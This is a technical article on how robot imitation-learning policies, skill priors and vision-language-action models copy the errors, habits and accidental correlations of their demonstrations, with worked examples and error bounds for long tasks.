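# How generative policies and skill models copy the faults of their demonstrations, and what that means for reusing them in long tasks

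## Demonstrations, generative policies and skills: the background

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a robot, learns to act from recorded examples. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of observations and actions in which a person or some other controller, the demonstrator, attempts a task. Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person drives the arm remotely while a computer logs the camera images, joint angles and commands. Engineers then fit a generative model to the recordings, which learns a probability distribution over actions and can draw new samples from it. In the process, the model learns the faults in the demonstrations along with the skills. Engineers often use the fitted model as the starting point for learning longer or harder tasks by trial and error.

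### One task and its vocabulary

For example, a one-armed kitchen robot might have to put a mug away by fetching it from the counter, opening a cupboard and placing the mug inside.

The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the arm's joint angles, the position of the mug and the angle of the cupboard door. The robot gets only an observation of the state, through cameras and joint sensors, though papers often write $s$ for both the state and the observation. An action $a$ is the command for one control step, such as a target speed for each joint and for the gripper. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish.

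A reward is a number that the robot receives after each step. In the simulated kitchen that Shi, Lim and Lee (2022), in *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used as a test, the arm earns 1 for each of four subtasks (microwave, kettle, burner, light) that it finishes in the right order, and otherwise nothing. The mug task could work the same way, with 1 for each of its three parts. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a rollout,

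$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and $T$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the task. At ten commands a second, a one-minute mug task has a horizon of 600. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its expected return by trying actions and seeing what reward follows. Downstream reinforcement learning does this on a new or harder task, starting from a model that demonstrations have already shaped.

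A robot is very unlikely to learn a task like this from scratch because the reward is sparse. At least 597 of the 600 steps give no reward, and an arm moving at random will almost never carry a mug to a cupboard, so the robot has little to learn from. Engineers can write a denser function that rewards partial progress, but according to the tutorial *Robot Learning* (2025), designing one takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. *Robot Learning* instead proposes using previously collected trajectories to guide the learning, which also limits erratic and dangerous exploration on real hardware.

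### Copying as maximum likelihood

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. It trains a policy by ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_n \mid s_n).$$

Here $(s_n, a_n)$ is the $n$-th of $N$ recorded state-action pairs, $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $\hat\theta$ is their values after training. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the actions the demonstrator took. The probabilities in a given state sum to one, so the network cannot raise all of them. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best fit is the demonstrator's own distribution. If people took the mug by the handle seven times in ten and by the rim three times in ten, the policy will use the two grasps in the same proportions.

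That formula has no reward term, so a fumbled grasp counts as much as a clean one. The survey *Deep Generative Models in Robotics* (Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) lists among the field's basic difficulties the mismatch between the training objective, which is to resemble the data, and the user's goal, which is to complete the task.

Many early systems minimised the squared difference between predicted and recorded actions. This is the same maximum-likelihood objective under the assumption that the right action follows a single bell curve of fixed width, which can cause errors when there are several good actions. Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driver who could turn left or right, where the average of the two steers straight ahead. Similarly, if a kettle stands between the arm and the mug, and half the demonstrators reach around it on each side, the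 average reach goes through the kettle. A bigger network doesn't help, because the output still has only one peak. A generative policy helps because it models a whole distribution over actions, which can have several peaks, and samples from it.

### Three kinds of model

Most current models output an action chunk, a short sequence of consecutive actions, instead of one action at a time. The robot gets less feedback while executing a chunk, so it often executes only the first few actions before observing again and predicting a new chunk.

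A variational autoencoder over action chunks compresses each chunk into a short code. SPiRL, the method that Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, introduced, trains one like this:

1. Cut a random stretch of $H$ consecutive actions out of a demonstration.
2. Pass it through an encoder network, which outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian over a latent vector $z$ (ten numbers, in SPiRL).
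3. Draw a $z$ from that Gaussian and pass it through a decoder network, which outputs $H$ reconstructed actions $\hat a_i$.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce

$$\sum_{i=1}^{H}(a_i-\hat a_i)^2+\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid a_{1:H})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term asks for faithful reconstruction. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It keeps the codes packed around zero, so that a freshly drawn $z$ also decodes into a plausible motion. The code $z$ is a skill: one region of the latent space might decode into closing the gripper, another into pulling a handle. (Some papers, SPiRL's included, give the name to the action sequence itself.)

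SPiRL also trains a network, $p(z \mid s)$, to predict which skills the demonstrators used in each state. This is a behaviour prior, a model of which actions or skills are likely in each state. Pertsch and colleagues chose a training loss that penalises the prior for leaving out any skill that occurs in the data. That is sensible for exploration, but it means a skill that got into the data by mistake keeps its share of the probability. Variational autoencoders can also be policies themselves. ACT, one of the four policies compared in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), is a conditional variational autoencoder with about 52 million parameters that outputs chunks directly.

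A flow-matching policy reaches the distribution by another road, turning random noise into actions. Liu gives the training recipe, which carries over to chunks unchanged:

1. Take a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ and random Gaussian noise $x_0$ of the same shape.
2. Pick a random $t$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: $x_t = t x_1 + (1-t)x_0$.
3. Train a network $v_\theta(x_t,t,s)$ to output $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the noise to the chunk.

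To act, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and turns it into an action chunk by following the network's directions in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$. One draw may produce a reach to the left of the kettle and the next a reach to the right, and few produce a reach that hits it. Diffusion policies work similarly, but their network learns to predict the noise added to an action during training, and sampling removes noise a little at a time. Both methods need several passes through the network for every chunk.

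A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger policy that takes camera images, a language instruction and usually the robot's joint readings, and outputs robot actions. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on robot data. RT-2, the first VLA, wrote actions as text tokens in 2023. A later model, π0, added a flow-matching module and trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Flow matching is therefore often part of a VLA. VLAs add web knowledge and language to the action model, but the robot part still learns mostly by copying, usually in two stages, and faults can enter at either one. *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026) describes the standard procedure as large-scale pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the target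 task.

### Two ways to reuse the model

One way is to treat the fitted model as a starting policy. The robot runs rollouts with it and collects rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the weights. The aim is to get past the "imitation ceiling", the term *FORCE* (2026) and earlier literature use for the limit that the quality of demonstrations places on a policy that only copies them. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) cites RIPT-VLA, which raised the success rate of a policy trained on a single demonstration from 4% to 97% using only a success-or-failure reward. This kind of reward needs some initial successes to reinforce, and four in a hundred rollouts were enough.

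The other way is to keep the decoder fixed and use it as a store of skills. A new, higher-level policy $\pi(z \mid s)$ picks a skill, the decoder turns it into $H$ actions, the robot carries them out, and the higher-level policy picks again. With ten actions to a skill (the length that Shi and colleagues used), the mug task shrinks from 600 decisions to 60. The discounting gets kinder too. At $\gamma = 0.99$ per decision, a reward on the last of 600 steps is worth about 0.002 at the start, and on the last of 60 skills about 0.55. In SPiRL the higher-level policy maximises

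$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,z_t)-\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward summed over the $H$ steps of a skill and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the behaviour prior holds the policy back.

Pertsch and colleagues tested this in simulation on a maze, a block-stacking task and a kitchen, all with sparse rewards. For the maze, they trained the skills on 85,000 trajectories through small mazes and then set a goal in a larger one. SPiRL learned to reach the goal. None of the comparison methods reached it even once during training, including learning from scratch, fine-tuning a cloned policy, and choosing among the same skills without the prior. The failure of the last method shows that a set of skills is of little use without some guide to which ones are worth trying in each situation. They also found that cloned policies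 were hard to fine-tune on long tasks, but RIPT-VLA and similar methods now do this with far larger models.

The two routes have also begun to overlap. HAF, a humanoid-robot method from August 2026, keeps the weights of a flow-matching VLA fixed and uses reinforcement learning to choose the VLA's input noise. The noise then serves as a skill code, and the whole VLA serves as the decoder.

Training by copying demonstrations is close to universal among vision-language-action models (VLAs). Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reviewed 89 works published up to October 2026 and found that VLAs for manipulation now mostly predict action chunks with flow-matching or diffusion modules, and that supervised fine-tuning on the target robot is the default. Reinforcement learning is newer and less widespread. Of the 22 main models they compare, seven stand out for how they are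 trained after pretraining, but only two of those seven for using reinforcement learning. One of the two, π*0.6, more than doubled the robot's throughput on the hardest of its tasks and roughly halved its failure rate. Most robots running a VLA today are therefore probably using a policy that closely copies its training data.

### What the copy contains

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Skill Preferences* that generative models fitted to demonstrations "inherit the biases of the underlying data". They were objecting to earlier skill-learning methods, which assumed a clean set of expert demonstrations that real projects seldom have. They instead weighted the demonstrations by human judgements of quality. The word "biases" covers at least three different things, which call for different treatment.

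Errors are actions that make the outcome worse by the task's measure. For example, the demonstrator misses the handle, drops the mug, or bangs the door against the next cupboard. Anyone who can measure the return can in principle find these errors, and a project with enough clean recordings can discard the ones that contain errors.

Habits and preferences are choices among acceptable alternatives. Urain and colleagues note that demonstrators differ in their preferences and strategies as well as in skill. For example, one person takes the mug by the rim, another works slowly, and a third always opens the cupboard before touching the mug. These habits need not lower the return on the original task, but the third can lower it considerably on a later task that requires picking up the mug first, if the behaviour prior gives that order almost no probability. Shi and colleagues tested a similar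 case with a second kitchen task whose order of subtasks was rare in the demonstrations. No measure of success on the original data would reveal such a habit, and whether it counts as a fault depends on the robot's next task.

Accidental correlations are cues that accompanied the right action in the recordings but were not the reason for it. If the mug always stood left of the sink, "reach left of the sink" predicts the data as well as "reach for the mug", and nothing in behaviour cloning favours the second. Kadam and Parsa report two sets of tests that suggest VLAs have this problem, both built on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. In the first, OpenVLA and π0, which had each scored above 90% on the standard version, fell to 0% after the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions. In the second, changing the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success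 from about 95% to under 30%, and many of the models largely ignored the instruction. The falls in success are ambiguous, since a policy can also fail in a new position because it has no data there. Ignoring the instruction is stronger evidence, because it would be expected if the scene alone had been enough to predict the action during training. Discarding bad demonstrations does not remove this kind of fault, because the mug can be on the left in every recording even when all the recordings are flawless.

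## Working out which faults a fitted model will copy

A developer can predict many of a policy's faults from the dataset before training, because behaviour cloning has a known best solution. This mostly involves counting who supplied which training pairs and how they acted, then looking for cues in the scene that happened to coincide with those actions.

### What maximum likelihood optimises

Write $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ for the distribution of actions that the demonstrators took in state $s$. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give the identity that ties behaviour cloning to this distribution:

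$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] - H_D .$$

The averages are over the recorded states and pairs, and $H_D$ is the average entropy of the demonstrators' choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. $H_D$ doesn't depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, so raising the log-likelihood lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy matches the demonstrators' distribution in every recorded state.

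At a single state the divergence is

$$\sum_a \pi_D(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_D(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} .$$

The training objective weights each action by how often the demonstrators took it, regardless of what happened next. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) omits reward from its formal statement of the problem.

The sum is also asymmetric. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something the demonstrators did even once in a thousand tries, but, as Ke and colleagues point out, there is no matching penalty for giving probability to actions that nobody took. Training therefore strongly pushes the policy to keep giving some probability to rare mistakes.

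Newer and larger models have kept this objective. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA with about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence, and the training objective they write down is an approximate log-likelihood. (Flow matching optimises an approximate lower bound on it.)

### The mixture rule

Most datasets come from several people. Suppose demonstrator $i$ has policy $\pi_i$ and contributed $n_i(s)$ training pairs at state $s$, or at states so similar that the network treats them alike. That person's share of the data there is

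$$w_i(s)=\frac{n_i(s)}{\sum_j n_j(s)} .$$

The average log-likelihood at $s$ is then

$$\sum_i w_i(s)\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_i w_i(s)\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\pi_\theta=\bar\pi$, so the ideal fitted policy is the average of the demonstrators' policies, weighted at each state by how many training pairs each person supplied there. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states the rule for demonstrators with equal shares, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the shares change with the input, as they do in robot data.

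For example, operator A supplies 30 pairs at the moment of grasping the mug and grasps cleanly 90% of the time. Operator B supplies 70 pairs and grasps cleanly 50% of the time. The fitted model grasps cleanly

$$0.3\times 0.9+0.7\times 0.5=62\%$$

of the time. Nobody in the dataset has a 62% success rate. The model is worse than A because B recorded more.

The weights are based on the number of training pairs, and a slow demonstration contains more pairs than a quick one. If two operators record the same number of demonstrations, but one takes 400 steps for a task that the other finishes in 200, the slower operator supplies two thirds of the pairs. If B is the slower operator and is equally slow throughout the task, the predicted rate of clean grasps is 63%, rather than the 70% predicted by counting demonstrations. Drawing a demonstration at random first, and then a pair from within it, removes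 this bias.

Pauses are an extreme case. Suppose an operator hovers above the mug for 40 steps while judging the distance, then descends. The dataset has 40 pairs at that spot with the action "stay still" and one with the action "go down". A policy that picks one action at a time, with no memory of how long it has waited, starts to descend with probability 1/41 at each step. On average it hovers for about as long as the operator did, but in roughly one run in eight it hovers more than twice as long.

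### Small datasets and replayed recordings

The mixture rule describes a model with plenty of data at each state. Robot datasets rarely have that much, because camera images almost never repeat exactly and each recorded observation comes with a single action.

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position, and then put the cup between those positions. The policy replayed one of the neighbouring recordings almost exactly, whereas a policy that had learned the general pattern would have blended the neighbouring motions. It still replayed a training motion when the researchers showed it pictures of a cat and a dog. A plain lookup table, which finds the most similar training image and returns its recorded actions, performed about as well on small datasets in 0.34%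 of the computing time. The researchers measured only how closely the policy repeated a recording, and they note that the repeated motion could be highly ineffective.

Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, tested when a diffusion policy learns the full mixture of actions that demonstrators could take. They built an artificial task with four equally good ranges of action at every observation and trained policies on 1,000 observation-action pairs. When each observation had only one recorded action, the policy kept choosing from the range recorded there, even when sampled repeatedly. When ten observations had 100 recorded actions each, it chose evenly from all four ranges. With 100,000 pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation recovered the mixture too. They leave open whether the largest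 robot models have data that dense.

This changes how the 62% shows up. In a sparse dataset the policy may grasp cleanly nearly every time at one mug position and fumble nearly every time at another, depending on which recording is closest, with something like 62% as the average over positions. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by repeating rollouts from the same start. Twenty fumbles out of twenty at one spot suggest a bad recording nearby, or no recording nearby at all. Fumbles that come and go at the same spot suggest a mixture. (Sparse data also drops good actions that the demonstrators would sometimes have taken, which matters for later reinforcement learning.)

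### Models that average and models that reproduce

The derivation above assumed that the network can represent any distribution. A policy trained on squared error can't, which is why its average reach goes through the kettle. To avoid this, Ke and colleagues propose minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_D)$, which heavily penalises actions the demonstrators would not take and lets the policy reach around just one side of the kettle. Their methods need rollouts of the learner or an expert who answers queries, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough.

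Averaging also affects mistakes. Suppose the clean grasps in the example close the gripper at the right spot and the other 38% close it 3 cm short. The squared-error policy closes it $0.38\times 3=1.14$ cm short every time. If the mug's handle allows 2 cm of error, this policy always succeeds and beats both operators. If it allows 1 cm, the policy always fails, although most of the recorded grasps were fine. A well-fitted flow or diffusion policy succeeds 62% of the time in both cases. A policy trained on absolute error learns the median, so here it closes the gripper at the right spot. In the pause example, the squared-error policy descends at about a fortieth of the proper speed, so it can look frozen.

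A model that averages demonstrated actions can turn occasional mistakes into a constant offset, and can produce a new failure where demonstrators made different good choices. It also smooths away small errors scattered evenly around the right action, such as those from a trembling hand. A model that reproduces the distribution of actions keeps both the tremor and the occasional mistakes at their original rates, and rarely produces an action between the demonstrated ones.

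How much of this happens in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) confirm the contrast on data built to have two good actions at the same state. Flow policies learned both actions, while regression predicted one in the middle. They then compared the two methods on 28 standard benchmarks with the same network architectures. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly those that require precision.

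In their most telling test, Pan and colleagues averaged the flow policy's own outputs. If the policy had learned separate left and right actions, executing the mean of 64 samples should have made it fail badly. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on a pushing task, from 99% to 97% in the simulated kitchen, and from 80% to 76% on a task of hanging up a tool, so the policy had not learned separate actions. They think this is again because the data is sparse, and the recordings rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. Both kinds of policy can then switch sharply from one behaviour to another as the observation changes.

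The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise cites similar average success on LIBERO for diffusion and for regression on absolute error. In the kitchen task, Pan and colleagues found that regression policies finished the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did. Either kind of model can therefore copy a habit such as opening the cupboard before touching the mug.

Whether a model averages its demonstrations or reproduces them should matter most when the data are dense, as when several people demonstrate the same few scenes hundreds of times, or when the observation is a handful of numbers instead of an image. Ai and colleagues warn that naive training on data of mixed quality makes a model average different modes and perform poorly, even though their own model uses flow matching. A perfectly fitted flow model would reproduce the mixture of modes instead of averaging them,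 but the results would be suboptimal either way. To address this, they labeled each recording with its speed, quality and mistakes.

### Variation and support suboptimality

For anyone planning to improve the copy later, the main question about a fault is whether the dataset contains anything better. Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, split it into two measurable gaps. Let $R(o,A)$ be the reward from executing action chunk $A$ after observation $o$, and let the support be the set of chunks to which the demonstrator gives some probability. Variation suboptimality means that, for some $\delta>0$,

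$$\max_{A\,\in\,\mathrm{Supp}(o)} R(o,A)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid o)}\big[R(o,A)\big] > \delta .$$

The demonstrator sometimes acts well, but its average action is worse than its best one. Support suboptimality means that

$$\max_{A} R(o,A)\;-\;\max_{A\,\in\,\mathrm{Supp}(o)} R(o,A) > \delta .$$

The demonstrator never takes the best possible action. The two left-hand sides add up to the distance between the demonstrator's average and that action.

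With a reward of 1 for a clean grasp and 0 for a fumble, the two-operator example has a variation gap of $1-0.62=0.38$ and no support gap. Better selection from the existing data could close the variation gap completely. If every operator carried the mug at half the speed the robot could safely manage, the shortfall in speed would be a support gap, and no selection of recordings would help.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested a clear example of the second gap. In their vehicle simulation, the demonstrator steered towards a goal while holding a fixed target speed, so it never braked to a halt. They tried several rewards, including one for reaching the goal at zero speed. Plain imitation with flow matching achieved about the same reward as the demonstrator, as the mixture rule predicts. Weighting the recordings by reward can't produce braking either, because weighting can't raise a probability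 of zero. Their more sample-efficient reinforcement learning method learned to stop almost completely, but only once they added random noise to the actions it tried.

Both gaps depend on the reward, so each new task requires working them out again. The habit of opening the cupboard first becomes a support gap if a later task requires picking up the mug first and no operator did so. Adding demonstrations from an operator who sometimes picks up the mug first turns it into a variation gap, which is much easier to fix.

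The definitions also cover only a single chunk and don't account for the state the robot is in afterward. A small gap at each step can grow into a large loss over a long task.

### Copied correlations

So far the state $s$ has stood for whatever the network conditions on, and that includes any accidental cues in the observation.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how well a VLA could perform without instructions. In a pilot experiment, they trained a model on camera images alone and ran it on 24 simulated household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture with instructions. The scene nearly always revealed the task. For example, a can beside an open drawer meant "put the can in the drawer" in both training and testing.

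They repeated the comparison on the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark:

| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three, each scene has one task. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer could belong to any of ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what guessing the task would give.

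Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with a short inequality. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, and let $H(\ell\mid v)$ be the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has only the picture. Seeing the action too can remove some of that uncertainty, but never more than there was:

$$\underbrace{H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)}_{\text{what the action adds}}\;\le\;H(\ell\mid v).$$

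If each scene always comes with the same instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the left is too. A policy that ignores the instruction then achieves the same likelihood as one that follows it. With ten equally common tasks per scene, the uncertainty is about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction has a much lower likelihood.

The pilot shows that a model can score well on these tests without the instruction, but not that ordinary VLAs ignore it. The 97.4% on Goal suggests that a model does use language when its training scenes are ambiguous. But a model that works without the instruction can fail once the scenes change. In a third pilot, Lian and colleagues trained on two varied sets of real robot recordings. The model without instructions reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. In an unfamiliar simulator, its success rate was close to zero,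 while their ordinary baseline, with instructions, reached 55.2%. Adding a training term that ties the model's action features to the instruction raised the baseline's success rate to 66.5%.

A builder can check for the problem before training by counting how many different instructions occur with each scene. If most scenes have only one, the policy can learn to infer the task from the image and ignore the instruction. Lian and colleagues recommend recording several tasks in the same scene, so that the image alone no longer determines the task.

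The earlier name for this kind of fault is causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings the light predicts braking very well, so the cloned policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road the policy controls the brake itself, so the light stays off until the policy brakes, and a policy that relies on the light to decide when to brake doesn't start braking.

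Their experiments show why this fault is hard to catch. In the video game Pong, they drew the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. The policy trained on these images predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained on the plain screen, but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving study in which adding the car's recent path improved held-out perplexity from 0.99 to 0.83 (lower is better) but roughly halved the distance driven and more than doubled the number of interventions. Held-out demonstrations contain the same misleading cue as the training set, so a policy that uses the cue gets a lower validation loss. A sign of this fault is that adding an input improves prediction but worsens rollouts.

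de Haan and colleagues dealt with it by training a policy that could switch each input on or off, then using trial rollouts or questions to the expert to find the right combination. Researchers are still working on the problem. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the human demonstrator was looking and uses that in training to steer the network towards the cues that mattered.

### When the copy beats its demonstrators

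Under the mixture rule with equal shares, a model's expected reward is the average of its demonstrators' expected rewards, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can never beat the best demonstrator on the task. There are two ways around this result, but both have conditions that robot data often fail to meet.

One is to take the most likely action instead of sampling from the distribution. In language models, lowering a setting called temperature shifts probability towards the most likely outputs, and near zero this amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. In the grasping example, the clean grasp has 62% of the probability, so a policy that always takes the most likely action always grasps cleanly and beats operator A's 90%.

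Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers on online chess games from Lichess between humans rated up to a set limit. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Ordinary sampling gave no such gain. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. This fits their explanation that a weak player makes reasonable moves until one big blunder, and that different players blunder differently. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The moves in its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players' remaining mistakes are too similar to cancel out.

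Their exact condition is that the most likely action must, on average over the test situations, earn more reward than the best demonstrator does. This can hold even if most demonstrators are wrong, as long as their errors differ. Suppose operator B grasps cleanly only 20% of the time. The mixture now has $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.2=41\%$ clean grasps. If the other 59% divides evenly among three kinds of fumble, each has about 20%, and the clean grasp is still the most likely action. If all 59% is the same fumble, a low-temperature policy makes that fumble every time, whereas sampling from the mixture would still produce a clean grasp 41% of the time.

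Abreu and colleagues show that a model can be much more accurate than its demonstrators when their errors are independent. They fine-tuned a small language model on text by simulated experts who each got 20% of a set of invented facts right and made independent random errors about the rest. With 100 experts and a temperature of zero, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. They add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote won't always help.

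The other way round the limit is for each demonstrator to supply more data where they are better. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$ with expected rewards $r_a(s)$ and $r_b(s)$, a necessary condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_a(s)-r_b(s))\,(w_a(s)-w_b(s))\big]>0 .$$

Suppose operator A succeeds at 90% of grasps and 50% of door openings, and operator B the reverse, so each averages 70%. If each supplies 80% of the pairs for their better skill, the model averages 82% without any change of temperature. Such a split is plausible for text, since lawyers write more about law than other people do. In teleoperation the reverse may well be true, because an operator who is bad at grasping hesitates, misses and tries again, which all adds to the dataset. If each operator supplies 80% of the pairs for their worse skill, the model averages 58%, below the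 70% that each operator averages.

Voting is also harder to apply to robots than to chess. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes a finite list of possible outputs, but a flow policy produces continuous motions and has no direct equivalent of their temperature setting. The nearest simple substitute is to start from zero noise instead of random noise. When Pan and colleagues tried this, the success rate was the same on two tasks and fell from 80% to 78% on the third. If the policy has memorised one action for each observation, it has no alternative actions to vote on.

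Operators also share many errors because they use the same controller, look through the same cameras and often learn from the same instructor. Pfrommer and colleagues note that even the best demonstrations are often suboptimal, especially in speed. If every operator slows down before touching the mug, slowing down is the most common action in the data, and a lower temperature only makes the robot do it more reliably.

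## Estimating the loss over a long task

Over a whole task, the loss depends on where each action chunk leaves the robot as well as on the gaps within the chunk.

Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy over a full rollout, $\pi^\star$ for the best possible policy, $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ for the fitted policy. The total gap splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi_D)}_{\text{demonstrator's shortfall}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_D)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imitation gap}} .$$

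The demonstrator's shortfall stays the same however many recordings the same people make. The imitation gap, the policy's failure to match them, normally shrinks with more data. It can be negative, as it was for the chess models that outperformed the players they learned from. Nearly all the theory concerns the imitation gap. For example, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures loss against a demonstrator that isn't assumed to be optimal, so a policy can satisfy the paper's guarantee and still be bad at the task.

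### Telling which part dominates

The simplest test is to run the policy from the same starting positions that the operators faced and compare success rates. Suppose the operators grasp the mug cleanly 62% of the time, the policy manages 45%, and a perfect policy would always succeed. The demonstrator's shortfall is then 38 points, and the imitation gap is 17 points. More data of the same kind could bring the policy up to about 62%. The comparison needs a fair number of rollouts, since a success rate measured over fifty rollouts has a standard error of about 7 points when the true rate is 62%.

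Discarding failed recordings complicates the estimate. The remaining demonstrations all succeed, but they can still include fumbles that the demonstrator recovered from. Counting how often each stage succeeds on the first attempt is more informative than counting successful demonstrations.

It also helps to plot a learning curve by training on a quarter, half and all of the data and measuring the success rate in rollouts each time. If success is still rising, the imitation gap matters and more recordings should help. If it has levelled off near the operators' own rate, most of the remaining loss is their shortfall. A curve that levels off well below that rate suggests a problem that more of the same data won't fix, such as a misleading cue or information that the operators had and the cameras don't capture.

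### How small errors compound

Suppose the gripper stops a centimetre to the left of the mug's handle. No operator stopped there, so the training data has no example of what to do next, and the policy is more likely to make a second mistake. It closes the gripper and knocks the mug over. The scene now looks even less like the training data, and the next action is worse still.

The classical bound, due to Ross and Bagnell (2010), comes from assuming the worst about what happens after the first mistake. Let $H$ be the horizon (600 steps for the mug task), and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in a state the demonstrator would visit. Until its first mistake the policy is in exactly such states, so the chance of the first mistake falling on any given step is at most $\varepsilon$. If each step can earn up to 1 and a mistake forfeits everything from then on,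 the expected loss is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)\approx\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

With one mistake per 10,000 steps, the expected loss over a 600-step task is 18 points out of a possible 600. For a task twice as long, it is 72 out of 1,200, so the loss quadruples and its share of the total reward doubles. If a mistake lost only the reward for the step on which it happened, the expected loss over 600 steps would be 0.06 points.

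Foster and colleagues note that Ross and Bagnell found a three-state example in which the quadratic growth actually occurs. Many robot mistakes are milder. Missing a mug's handle and trying again takes a couple of seconds, while dropping the mug on the floor ends the task.

The same quadratic term appears when the bound counts demonstrations. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, quote a result of Rajaraman and colleagues for a task with $S$ distinct states and $T$ recorded demonstrations:

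$$J(\pi_D)-\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat\pi)\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^2 S\log T}{T}.$$

The bound holds even if the demonstrator acts randomly and badly. In the worst case, no method that sees only the demonstrations can do much better. Doubling $H$ quadruples the bound, and bringing it back down takes a little over four times as many demonstrations. The formula is useful for seeing how the bound scales, but not for forecasting a robot's success rate. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, even a task with only 1,000 states and 600 steps needs 600,000 demonstrations before the bound drops below the total reward available.

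### The dispute over horizon

Foster and colleagues argue that much of this dependence on horizon comes from the analysis and the choice of loss. They study behaviour cloning with the log loss, which is the maximum-likelihood objective that most generative policies optimise or approximate. For a deterministic demonstrator they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_D)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{T},$$

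where $R$ is the most reward that a whole rollout can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. The horizon doesn't appear explicitly.

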